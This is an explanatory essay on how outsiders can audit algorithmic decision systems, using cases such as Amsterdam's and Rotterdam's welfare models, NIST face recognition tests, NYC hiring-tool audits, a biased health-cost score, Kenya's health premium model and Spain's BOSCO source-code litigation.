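A developer can test thoroughly for bias, publish almost everything and still get unexpected results when the system is used. Amsterdam built Smart Check to predict which welfare applications were likely to contain errors and needed investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodologies Archive* (2026), a collection by a group of investigative journalists, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find a higher share of ineligible people among those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform its own caseworkers.

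Smart Check added up a separate curve for each input, so the city's staff could see how each input affected the score. If it had been a neural network, they would have had to rely much more on testing to check it for bias.

MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reported in 2025 that in tests before the pilot, the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers largely closed this gap by changing how much weight each past case had in training. But when the city tried it on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

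The earlier tests may have been done carefully. But the city knew the true answers only for people it had already investigated, and those people may have differed from the applicants in the pilot. Correcting a model for one group can also shift its errors onto another. An applicant the model flagged during the pilot would have learned little from the reassuring test results and would have needed the pilot's error rates.

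The journalists' access is worth copying. When Lighthouse asked for documents, code and data in January 2023, the city complied at once, though similar requests elsewhere had taken over a year. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual people's outcomes, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and the city ran them on its machines and returned only the totals. A lender could likewise run tests written by a challenger who distrusts the groups or measures in its report, ideally with experts from both sides watching.

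Other governments had no results to disclose. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run the code designed to test its welfare model for bias, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. A challenger should therefore first ask whether anyone has tested the model. A "no" is useful because the organisation then has no error rates to cite in its defence.

### Face recognition tests and a single police search

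Developers of face recognition can submit their networks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US body that found the large differences in false matches between groups. NIST runs the software on its own computers with photographs the developers have not seen, so they cannot train on the test photographs or choose which results to publish.

In one series of tests, NIST imitates a database search and measures how often the software fails to find a person who is in the database, and how often it returns a match above the threshold for a person who isn't. In results published in 2018, the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% in 2014. NIST attributed much of the improvement to neural networks. It has kept testing new versions, and the leading ones still fail in well under 1% of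 searches with good mugshots.

These results do not mean that a police match is more than 99% reliable, and the facts in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) show why. After a robbery in November 2019, detectives sent a still from surveillance footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and asked for a better image. The detectives then sent the raw footage to the New York police. A detective there captured another still, ran a search and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two witnesses later picked Arteaga's photograph from sets of six.

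The same footage had produced no match at one office and a suspect at the other. The image, the database and perhaps the software differed between the two searches, and a NIST figure measures only how the software performs on NIST's own images. Arteaga's lawyers cited research, including NIST's, showing that face recognition can perform poorly on low-resolution images. They also argued that operators edit the image before the search and that a person then chooses which candidate to pass on.

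That choice matters most when the culprit isn't in the database. The report from the New York police ranked the first ten candidates for each image. Software that returns the most similar faces whatever their scores will produce a list even when every face on it is wrong.

In an invented example, police run 100 searches. The culprit is in the database in 60 of them, and the analyst gives detectives the right name in 45 of those and no name in the other 15. In the remaining 40 searches, the culprit is not in the database, and the analyst gives detectives a lookalike's name in 15. Detectives receive 60 names, of which 15, or 25%, are wrong. This could happen even if the software had a failure rate of 0.2% on good photographs.

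To measure the error rate of such searches, someone would have to test the whole procedure, with the same analysts searching the same database for people filmed by similar cameras. The tester would have to leave some of those people out of the database. Arteaga's lawyers were right to ask for the software's error rates and whether these reflected "test or operational conditions". The state had given them the candidate lists but no error rates, and the appeal court reversed the order that had refused them further disclosure. NIST results are still useful to a defendant because a high error rate on good photographs is a reason to doubt a match from a bad one, though a low rate doesn't show that such a match is reliable.

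### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated certain automated tools that employers use in hiring or promotion, including neural networks and simpler statistical scores. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* describes two main duties. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias each year, and the employer must publish the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses such a tool, which characteristics the tool evaluates, what data it uses and how to request an alternative.

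The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

An impact ratio does not measure how often a tool makes mistakes. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 while rejecting many good candidates. A low ratio is a reason to demand the tool's error rates, but it does not show which rejections were wrong, because the auditor does not have to find out who would have done the job well. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits cover only race and gender, so they do not help a candidate who suspects discrimination by age or disability.

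Few employers have published audit reports or notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers' websites that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. These counts don't measure how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use a tool that the law covers, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it does.

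The published audits may also be skewed towards good results. Most of the audits behind the Consumer Reports figures showed ratios above the regulators' warning level, although other research suggested that many hiring tools fall below it. The researchers suspected that employers post good results and withhold bad ones, because a bad result could invite a discrimination lawsuit and lawyers may consider not publishing less risky. If so, averaging the published figures would give a false picture of hiring tools even if every figure were accurate.

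Enforcement has done little to change that calculation. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller examined the city agency responsible and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the agency had found one. A statement from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

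Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Checking the posted reports more carefully will achieve little if the agency cannot find the employers that posted none. A legislature could help by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a statement, even if only to declare that it uses no such tool. An employer that posted no audit would then either have filed a declaration that an inspector could check or have committed a violation that anyone could see.

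## Inspecting the training data

A high error rate for self-employed borrowers doesn't show why the lender's network makes mistakes about them. The cause is often in the training data, and an auditor who finds it there knows which queries to run next and what repair to ask for. Much of the search doesn't require the records themselves. An auditor can start with tables of counts and a data dictionary, which lists every column with its meaning and source.

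| Possible fault | Tables or a data dictionary | Raw records | A rerun of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people | Counts by group, to compare with actual applicants | Counts for combinations that nobody tabulated | Whether adding the missing people changes decisions |
| Faulty labels | The label's definition and the instructions to staff | A sample of labels to check against the original files | How the network behaves with corrected labels |
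| Proxy label | What the label records | How the label differs from the true outcome, group by group | What a better label would change |
| Duplicates and leakage | When the lender recorded each input | Borrowers who appear in both training and test data | How far accuracy falls without them |
| Accidental cue | How often each outcome occurs by broker, branch or empty field | Cues in images or free text | Whether the network still does well once the cue is useless |

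### Missing people, faulty labels and repeated borrowers

To find out which groups are underrepresented, the auditor should compare the training data with the people the network scores, not with the whole population. If 20% of the lender's applicants are self-employed but only 2% of its training records are, the self-employed are underrepresented. The auditor needs counts as well as percentages, because 2% of 50,000 records is still 1,000 borrowers, which may be enough for the network to learn from. If there are only 1,000 records, 2% is 20 borrowers, and a few unlucky defaults could make self-employment look risky.

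To check the labels, the auditor can draw a few hundred records at random and have two people relabel them from the original files. Mistakes concentrated in one group do more harm than random ones, which mostly make a network less accurate. If the lender's staff wrongly marked 2% of salaried borrowers who repaid as defaulters, but 12% of self-employed borrowers who repaid, the network probably learned to underrate the self-employed.

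Borrowers who appear in both the training and test data can inflate a test result. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 test borrowers are also in the training data, and the network classifies 99% of those 2,000 correctly but only 85% of the other 8,000. The lender reports an accuracy of 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 85% = 87.8%, but the accuracy for new applicants will be 85%. The lender can let an auditor look for duplicates without revealing names by replacing each borrower's identifier with a code computed using a secret key, so that the same borrower has the same code in both files. This method misses duplicates if the lender recorded the borrower's details differently the second time.

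Information can also leak within a single record. If the inputs include the number of reminder letters sent, and the lender only sends reminders to people who have already missed payments, the network will do well in testing but poorly on new applicants, who haven't been sent any reminders yet. An outsider can spot this from a data dictionary alone if it gives the date the lender recorded each input.

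### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known proxy label comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers buy risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. The paper does not describe the score as a neural network, but a network trained on the same label would have the same racial bias.

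The developer had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, but the hospital used it to find the sickest patients. Sicker patients usually have higher medical costs, but less money is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs from insurance claims, the scores, the definition of the label, and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, including diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. They did not need the developer's national training set. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

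The racial disparity appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the model's scores with a measure of health. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients had costs $1,801 a year lower than White patients. Evaluating the model against its label, cost, would not have revealed the disparity, because the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A list of inputs would not have revealed it either, because the model did not use race.

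They then trained new models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest, changing only the label. With total cost as the label, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% by predicted risk were Black. With the number of active chronic conditions as the label, 26.7% were. The health label made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost label. A hospital that mainly wants to save money could defend the cost label on those grounds, but not if it tells patients that it selects by medical need.

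A separate simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result is more famous, but the retrained models are a better guide to what a new label would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no model has in advance.

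Human review barely raised the share of Black patients in the programme. Doctors could consider other patients with fairly high scores, and 19.2% of the people who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

A loan applicant who suspects that "never more than 30 days late" is a poor substitute for repayment could ask for the same comparison. The lender would group past borrowers by score and report how many in each group eventually repaid in full, separately for salaried and self-employed people. It could do this without releasing any records.

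### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

Accidental cues are harder to find in images, because no column lists them. In a 2018 study, Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One network, trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

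A drop like that can have innocent causes, such as differences in patients or labelling habits. A simple table suggested a more specific cause. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could do well by recognising the hospital. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the images without pneumonia. A program that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would therefore have an AUROC of roughly (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.86.

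Zech and colleagues next checked whether a network could tell which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images. Hospitals use different equipment, and the small metal markers that technicians place beside the patient also differ.

In the most informative comparison, the researchers retrained the network on two sets of images. In the first set, pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals. In the second, it was ten times as common at one of them. The network trained on the second set scored better on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. Since only the link between hospital and disease had changed, this is good evidence that the network had used the hospital as a cue.

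An auditor could have made the table from two columns, the hospital and the label. For the lender, the equivalent table would show default rates by broker, branch and missing field. If one broker's applicants defaulted ten times as often as the rest, the auditor would have reason to use queries to test whatever sets that broker's forms apart, such as the missing phone number.

### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's welfare model

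Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a learned model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it and promised "unbiased citizen outcomes". The model turned 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated around 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Some had to let investigators search their homes, and people could lose their benefits over small mistakes in their paperwork.

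Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 requests to public bodies under freedom of information laws. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code. It also sent the list of inputs, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. The file containing the trained model was missing from the code, so the journalists could not compute anyone's score.

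According to the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), getting that file took another year. The city argued that fraudsters would use it to game the system. The journalists replied that people can't change most of the inputs, such as their age, which influenced the score most. The city offered invented training data for building a similar model, and later a session on an isolated computer in its basement, but backed out both times. An independent committee heard the journalists' appeal in September 2022, and days later the city agreed to release the file.

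Rotterdam never agreed to release the training data. It sent charts of each input's distribution in a web page, and the journalists found the underlying records in the page's code. The records had no names, phone numbers or postcodes. They also lacked the labels showing whom the city had found to have broken the rules. The journalists took legal advice, restricted access to the records and planned to delete them after publication.

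| Material | What the journalists could do with it |
|---|---|
| Source code | See how the city prepared the inputs, and find a test for bias that it had written but not used |
| Model file | Compute the score of any real or invented person |
| Training data without labels | Run realistic people through the model, and see who was missing |
| Performance evaluations | Judge how well the model found violations overall |
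| Documentation | Learn that the label "fraud" included honest mistakes |

The Pulitzer Center says the training data made the experiment more robust but were not essential. It rates training data as very hard to get, code and model files as hard, and lists of inputs and performance evaluations as moderately hard. Caseworkers' handbooks and privacy assessments are the easiest to get. When dealing with an uncooperative agency, the journalists asked for documents first, so that they would still have something if the agency refused to release the code.

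### What the Rotterdam tests found

Lighthouse Reports tested two definitions of equal treatment. Under statistical parity, members of two groups are equally likely to be among the highest-scoring 10%:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here d = 1 means that a person is in that top tenth, and G marks the group. To test this, the journalists scored the real records and compared the groups. Controlled statistical parity adds the condition that everything else about the people, C, is the same:

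P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

This test involved scoring two copies of the records, one with everyone listed as a man and the other with everyone listed as a woman. The other inputs were tested the same way.

| Comparison | Real records | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Over-represented in the top tenth by a factor of almost 1.7 | With one child, by a factor of 1.09 |
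| Women and men | Women's average score 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher, and women 1.25 times as likely to be in the top tenth |
| People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement and people who had | Almost twice as likely | More than 1.5 times as likely |

The two columns are useful for different complaints. A parent who objects that the city investigates too many parents can cite the 1.7 figure, but one who claims that having a child raised their own score needs the second test. For most parents that effect would be small, because most of the difference came from other things parents tend to have in common, such as a past relationship.

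The journalists changed linked inputs together, such as being a parent and the number of children, to avoid creating impossible combinations. They found more than 130 such links by reading the code and looking at the records. When they gave everyone the combined characteristics of a migrant mother, more than 26% scored above the threshold, more than five times the figure for a single Dutch man.

Age changed the average score the most, from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of that size would have included about 880. The journalists needed only a count and a public statistic to find this shortfall.

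The way the city chose people for the training data is another reason for suspicion. It selected some at random, some after anonymous tips, and some through investigations of particular groups. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of those checked at random. This kind of selection can mislead a model. Suppose investigators find violations in 60% of the cases that begin with a tip and in 20% of random checks. If tips led to 80 of 100 investigations of women but only 20 of 100 investigations of men, and the rest were random checks, the records would show violations by 52 women and 28 men, even if both groups broke the rules equally often. An auditor who can see why each investigation began can compare women and men using only the random checks.

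Without the labels, the journalists could not calculate how often the model wrongly flagged women or young people. They proved that it gave some groups higher scores and that certain inputs caused part of the difference but, as Lighthouse Reports acknowledges, not that those scores were wrong. The tests could support a challenge to an investigation on the grounds that the city selected people by language, but a claim that the model was less accurate for migrants would also require the labels, ideally for people chosen at random.

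The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better at finding violations than random selection. If random checks find 21 violations per 100 people, the model would find about 32. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance charts for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description seems slightly too harsh, but about 68 of every 100 people investigated would still have done nothing wrong.

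Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, before the journalists had the file. The city told them that it had changed the selection of inputs four times but could not remove the bias. It accepted their overall findings, said its own tests had led to similar conclusions, and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It also asked them to delete the leaked records and declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

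Rotterdam's model added up the results of 500 small decision trees, each with up to nine questions, such as whether the recipient was a woman. If it had been a neural network, the journalists could still have run all the same tests, since those relied only on inputs and scores. But they could not have read from the file which inputs the model used and at what values its treatment of people changed. The shortage of young people in the training data might also have made scores for 20-year-olds even less predictable. A tree model treats all ages below the lowest age cutoff in its trees the same, while a network's score can keep changing as age moves outside the range of the training examples.

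### Rebuilding Kenya's health premium model

Journalists in Kenya worked without the model file. Since 2024, the Social Health Authority has charged people in informal work 2.75% of their income for public health insurance. Few of them have tax records, so a model uses 43 facts, such as what their roof is made of and whether they own a radio, to estimate what they can afford. The model is a linear regression, which multiplies each fact by a fitted number and adds the results. There are separate versions for towns and the countryside.

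According to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), the authority at first did not answer a request for details of the algorithm. After Kenya's Ombudsman intervened, the authority named the training data, a national survey of 17,000 households, and released the formula and the list of inputs, but not the fitted parameters. The journalists got the survey from the national statistics office, fitted the formula to 80% of the households and tested the result on the rest.

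Lighthouse Reports found that the rebuilt model overestimated the means of 80% of the poorest households and underestimated those of more than 60% of the wealthiest. It wrongly placed 39% of the households in the poorest 40% above that group. One elderly farming couple who sometimes skipped meals would have had to pay more than 2.5 times the correct premium, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio.

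Outsiders can work out the general pattern without rebuilding the model exactly. A regression of this kind explains a share of the variation between households, called R². On average, it places each household at only that fraction of its true distance from the mean. The rural model, which predicted the logarithm of a household's consumption, had an R² of 0.46. If a household's true value is 1.0 below the average, the model will typically place it 0.46 below. The household's estimated consumption and its premium are then both e^(1.0 − 0.46), or about 1.7, times what they should be. A household equally far above the average would pay about 0.58 of what it should. A neural network that predicts the same quantity equally well would tend to err in much the same way.

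The authority has since said, in a statement that Nairobi Leo published, that its tool uses the lower-bound estimate for each household and that this protects people on low incomes. The rebuilt model lacks this step, so if that is accurate, the journalists' figures may overstate how much poor households pay. But if the adjustment lowers every estimate by the same percentage, wealthy households also benefit, and the poor still pay a larger share of their means. The journalists also obtained a report by IDinsight, a consultancy that the authority had hired to evaluate its model. Shortly before the model's launch, the report called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households."

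Rebuilding works well for a linear regression because a given formula and dataset normally have only one best set of coefficients. Anyone who fits the same formula to the same households gets the same coefficients, and leaving some households out changes them only slightly. The one-unit lending network also ends with the same two weights, whatever weights training starts from.

There is no such guarantee for a larger neural network. In the earlier example, 13 of 20 equally accurate versions refused the applicant and 7 approved. The result depends on the random starting weights, the order of the examples, and when the developer stops training.

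A challenger who rebuilds the lender's network should therefore train it perhaps 20 times. If all 20 versions refuse good self-employed borrowers about twice as often as good salaried ones, the lender's network probably does too. The lender can respond by releasing its real error rates. But if the applicant's score ranges from 0.52 to 0.66 across the 20 versions, the challenger can't use them to establish what the real network would have decided.

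### When the records mislead, overwhelm or expose people

The network could score self-employed borrowers accurately even if the lender's records contain few of them, provided that income and debts predict repayment equally well for everyone. A network can also have a fault that does not show in any table of the data, because it has learned to use a combination of inputs that nobody thought to tabulate.

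Nobody can read all the training data for the largest models. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Ten trillion tokens are roughly 7.5 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute without a break about 57,000 years, so an auditor has to sample or search. A random sample of 3,000 documents will probably include an example of any type of document that makes up at least one in 1,000, but it will almost certainly miss a single person's medical file. A search for that person's name could find the file, unless it uses a nickname or a patient number.

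A list of training sources may be incomplete. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were no others. A challenger who gets a list should ask how the developer compiled it and check whether it includes material known to be in the data.

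Privacy is the strongest reason to withhold raw records. Rotterdam's inputs on welfare recipients included their mental health problems, the length of their last relationship and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. Even with names removed, a neighbour who knows someone's age, number of children and date of moving in might recognise the record. Recipients could avoid this problem by asking for their own data, and some used the GDPR to obtain their scores and the inputs behind them.

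An auditor who needs other people's records can ask the owner to run the tests and return only totals, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. The owner can also create synthetic records, which imitate the patterns in the real ones without describing anyone. Lighthouse Reports made such a set for Rotterdam, mainly to check that its results did not depend on testing the model with its own training records. The set also lets others repeat the tests without seeing real people's records. Most results were similar, but one was reversed. Women were over-represented in the highest-scoring tenth of the real records, while men were slightly more likely to be in that tenth of the synthetic ones. The test that changed only gender still showed that being a woman raised the score. Synthetic records are useful for developing a test, but someone should run the final version on the real ones.

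### What public summaries add

Two laws require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The EU's AI Act requires one from companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems that the public can use. Neither law covers a lender's credit-scoring network, so these summaries matter more to someone whose employer or landlord uses a chatbot to help make decisions.

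| | Raw access | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | A single record | Large public datasets by name, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume (fewer for small companies) | Sources or owners of datasets |
| Amount of data | Exact | Broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text | Ranges or estimates |
| Labels | The label on each example | Not required | The types of labels |
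| Personal information | Visible, so access needs safeguards | General description of sources such as user data | Whether the datasets include any |

An outsider can use the European list to check whether a model was trained on data from a large website. The Californian summary could show when the developer collected the data, which would help someone who suspects the data are out of date. Neither would let an auditor find duplicates, check labels or count the examples that describe a particular group.

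*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) looks at what companies have published under AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. OpenAI listed broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and said that collection began around 2018. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, published a similarly general summary. An illustrator could not tell from either summary whether the company had used a particular drawing.

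xAI is trying to have the law struck down. In the lawsuit it filed in December 2025, it called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that even a partial account of its sources would show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for factual, high-level descriptions that help consumers compare products.

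MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes a brief supporting the state, which argues that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and "benchmark contamination", meaning that the model has already seen a test's questions. Contamination is a real problem, but a summary that says "public internet data" would rarely expose it. Such a vague summary also weakens xAI's objection, because a rival would learn very little from it.

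In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One of the appeals judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair, because the law lists 12 topics without saying how much detail each requires.

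The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and Popular AI reports that developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether California must hold off enforcing the law against xAI for now. Whichever side wins, the district court still has the constitutional claims to decide, and it has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over.

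## Reading the source code

The source code shows what the lender's staff programmed the computer to do with the training data and with the network's score. How much an outsider can learn from the code depends on whether people wrote the decision rule or a training procedure fitted it.

### Rules that people wrote

A rule-based program for a public benefit turns each condition in the regulations into a line of code. Valdivia (2022), in *The Paradox of Efficiency*, gives an invented example in which applicants are eligible if their household has more than four members and they earn less than €15,000 a year. A woman who earns €14,459 and lives with six relatives qualifies. If a programmer reverses both inequality signs by mistake, the program rejects her and accepts applicants with higher salaries and small households. Anyone who compares the line with the regulation can see the error without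 running the program.

Reading code can also uncover faults that queries would probably miss. Suppose a faulty line affects only one applicant in 100,000. An auditor would have to send about 300,000 random applications for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, but a reader who works through the whole program will reach that line.

Even a rule-based program's decisions depend on its data as well as its code. If the program looks up an applicant's income in a tax database and the database returns the figure for the wrong year, the decision may be wrong even though the code looks correct.

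### What the lender's code would reveal

The code for a neural network contains many human decisions, and each part can contain errors.

| Part of the code | Error a reader could find | What else the challenger would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | An empty income field becomes zero | The decision record, to see whether the field was empty |
| Passing inputs to the network | Income and debt arrive in the wrong order | A rerun with the order corrected |
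| Training objective | Each default counts five times as much as each repayment | Scores and outcomes, to measure the effect |
| Architecture | The network takes in only the first 200 words of a supporting letter | A rerun with the key facts moved to the top |
| Threshold and overrides | A rule refuses anyone who has ever disputed a bill, whatever their score | The decision record, to see whether the rule applied |

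The first error could hurt some applicants and help others, as the three-input formula used earlier for the counterfactual explanation shows. The applicant's income of 2.4 and debt of 8 (both in thousands of dollars) gave a score of 0.57. Reading a blank income field as zero would have lowered the score to 0.28. Reading a blank debt field as zero would have raised it to 0.75, and the lender would have approved the loan.

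A line of code that looks wrong may be harmless, depending on the code in another file. Suppose the code swaps the income and debt columns. If it also did so during training, the weights were fitted to the swapped columns, and only the column names are wrong. If the swap happens only when the lender scores new applications, an applicant who earns $2,400 a month and owes $8,000 appears to earn $8,000 and owe $2,400, and scores 0.97. Large debts and small incomes would then produce the best scores. A challenger therefore needs both the code that trained the network and the code that runs it on live applications.

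The training objective is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Lenders usually lose more on a default than they earn on a good loan, so the staff might make each default count five times. In the one-unit network, the corrections for 100 borrowers, of whom 80 repaid, then cancel out at a score s where

80 × (1 − s) = 5 × 20 × s

This gives s = 0.44, so borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying now fall below the threshold of 0.60. Caution about defaults may be a legitimate business policy, but the lender can no longer say that its score estimates the probability of repayment, and a reader could prove from the code that it doesn't.

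None of these files shows whether the network marks down self-employed applicants, because that depends on the weights.

### Spain's electricity discount

The longest-running dispute over a public program's source code concerns BOSCO, which decides who gets Spain's electricity discount for vulnerable households. BOSCO is a rule-based program, with no learned model. According to the Tribunal Supremo (Supreme Court) judgment in the case, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), an electricity supplier enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag that the supplier has to follow. BOSCO gives a reason if it could not complete the check, but not if it finds that the applicant doesn't qualify.

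Civio, a non-profit newsroom and campaign group in Madrid, found signs of errors without seeing any code. It built a web page where people could check whether the published rules entitled them to the discount. According to Valdivia, whose essay discloses that an author was Civio's lawyer, thousands of people used the page, and some reported that they had been refused the discount despite being eligible according to the page. In effect, Civio had written a second program for the same rules. When the two programs give different results for the same facts, at least one is wrong, and checking the regulations can show which.

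Civio told the courts that BOSCO wrongly refused the discount to widows who qualified, and that it required large families to give a form of consent that was not in the regulations. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by FSFE, a charity that campaigns for free software, describes one of the complaints. A retired widow was entitled to the discount even if her income was above the usual limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically.

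The number of people affected by such errors is much less clear. FSFE reports that close to 1.5 million of an estimated 4.5 million eligible people won approval under the new system. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) gives 1.1 million out of 5.5 million. Neither gap measures BOSCO's mistakes, since many eligible people may never have applied. Civio also blamed the complexity of the process and the lack of information about refusals.

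In 2018, Civio asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents that would explain how it worked. The ministry did not answer. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* explains that the council rejected the ministry's security objections but accepted that intellectual property protected the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* includes the functional analysis and use cases that the ministry then released. Outsiders can use such documents to find rules that the designers misunderstood, but not mistakes that a programmer made when coding a correct design.

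Two courts then ruled against Civio, in December 2021 and April 2024, and both also accepted the security objection. They relied on a report by the official in charge of the computer systems, who warned that an attacker who studied the code could find an unknown weakness, read applicants' data (including whether they were disabled or victims of gender violence) and use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) adds that, according to the report, the attacker might reach the tax agency's data.

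### How the Supreme Court weighed the objections

On 11 September 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. The court agreed that copyright covers BOSCO, which Civio had conceded at the hearing, but held that such a right must be weighed against the public interest in access. Copyright exists mainly to let creators recover their investment, and that reason is much weaker when a public authority creates a program to carry out a public duty and does not compete in a market.

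The court also gave examples of conditions that could reduce the risk of misuse, including a ban on passing on the code, a signed promise to use it only for limited purposes, and a duty of confidentiality. Its final order does not impose any of them.

On security, the court accepted the lower courts' finding that disclosure makes a program's weaknesses more serious. But Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had said that this was true of any program, so treating it as decisive would have blocked every request for source code. The court found that the state had not described the particular risks well enough, and noted that the code contains no applicants' data. It added that outside scrutiny can expose weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The court acknowledged that this security benefit is as hypothetical as the risk, but the burden of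 justifying secrecy was on the state.

The most useful part of the judgment for other challengers is the court's holding that a functional explanation from the ministry was not enough, because outsiders could not use it to check exactly whether BOSCO's instructions matched the regulations. The court gave weight to the lack of stated reasons, the way an automatic program repeats an error across many cases, and the absence of an independent authority that checks such programs.

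Civio says the ruling applies to any program that public authorities use in ways that affect citizens. But the court held only that transparency "may require, on occasion" access to source code. A private lender could also easily argue that its case is different, because the judgment rests on a law about public information and the lender wrote its code to compete with other lenders.

A person refused by BOSCO still has to complain separately through the consumer services, because the court did not review any individual refusal in Civio's case. They may also be able to request an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, because a November 2024 decision by Spain's data protection agency, cited in the judgment, treated BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22.

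### After the judgment

At the end of 2025, Civio was still waiting for the code, and it made enforcing the ruling a goal for 2026. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that, as of August, Civio was using a €25,000 grant from the Digital Freedom Fund to prepare new requests to other authorities and document the arguments they use to resist the ruling. Vink does not mention any delivery of BOSCO's code. The two errors that Civio reported to the courts are therefore evidence that complaints and an independent version of the rules are useful, but not evidence of what reading the code would find.

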